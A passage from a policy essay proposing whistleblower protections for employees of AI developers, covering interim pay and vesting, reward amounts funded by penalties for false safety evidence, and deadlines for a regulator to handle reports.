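**Protection while the case continues.** Reinstatement two years later is of limited use to someone whose shares would have vested in the meantime. If an employee makes a plausible case of retaliation, the company should have to continue the employee's pay and vesting until a decision. This also reduces the reward that the state needs to offer. In the earlier example, suppose better protection cuts the chance of losing $3 million from 50 to 10 percent, and reliable follow-up raises the chance of a reward from 30 to 60 percent. The necessary reward falls from $5 million to

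(0.1 × $3,000,000) / 0.6 = $500,000

Penalties for false safety evidence would go into a reward fund, which would pay 15 to 30 percent of each penalty to the person whose report led to it. The reward should be at least $500,000, even if the regulator only orders a correction, because a report that stops a dangerous release may prevent the harm that would have justified a large fine. The maximum should be perhaps $10 million. Without a maximum, 15 percent of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $225 million, far more than most employees would need to cover their losses.

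The fund would be empty at first, and in California a single $1 million penalty would cover only two minimum awards. A yearly levy of 0.001 percent of revenue on large developers would raise $500,000 from a company with $50 billion in revenue. Officials who decide on penalties should not control the fund, or companies will suspect them of imposing fines to fill it.

**Deadlines.** The NRC's 30 days to acknowledge a report would be about a third of the time on the market for a model replaced as quickly as Mythos 5. An AI regulator should acknowledge a report within two working days and order the company to preserve its records at the same time. A specialist should assess the report within two weeks, or within 72 hours if it describes an imminent danger or model release. The regulator should obtain the original logs or rerun the disputed test within 30 days, and tell the employee the result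 within 90 days. If it misses the 90-day deadline, the employee should be able to take the report to an inspector general who has the power to investigate the delay.
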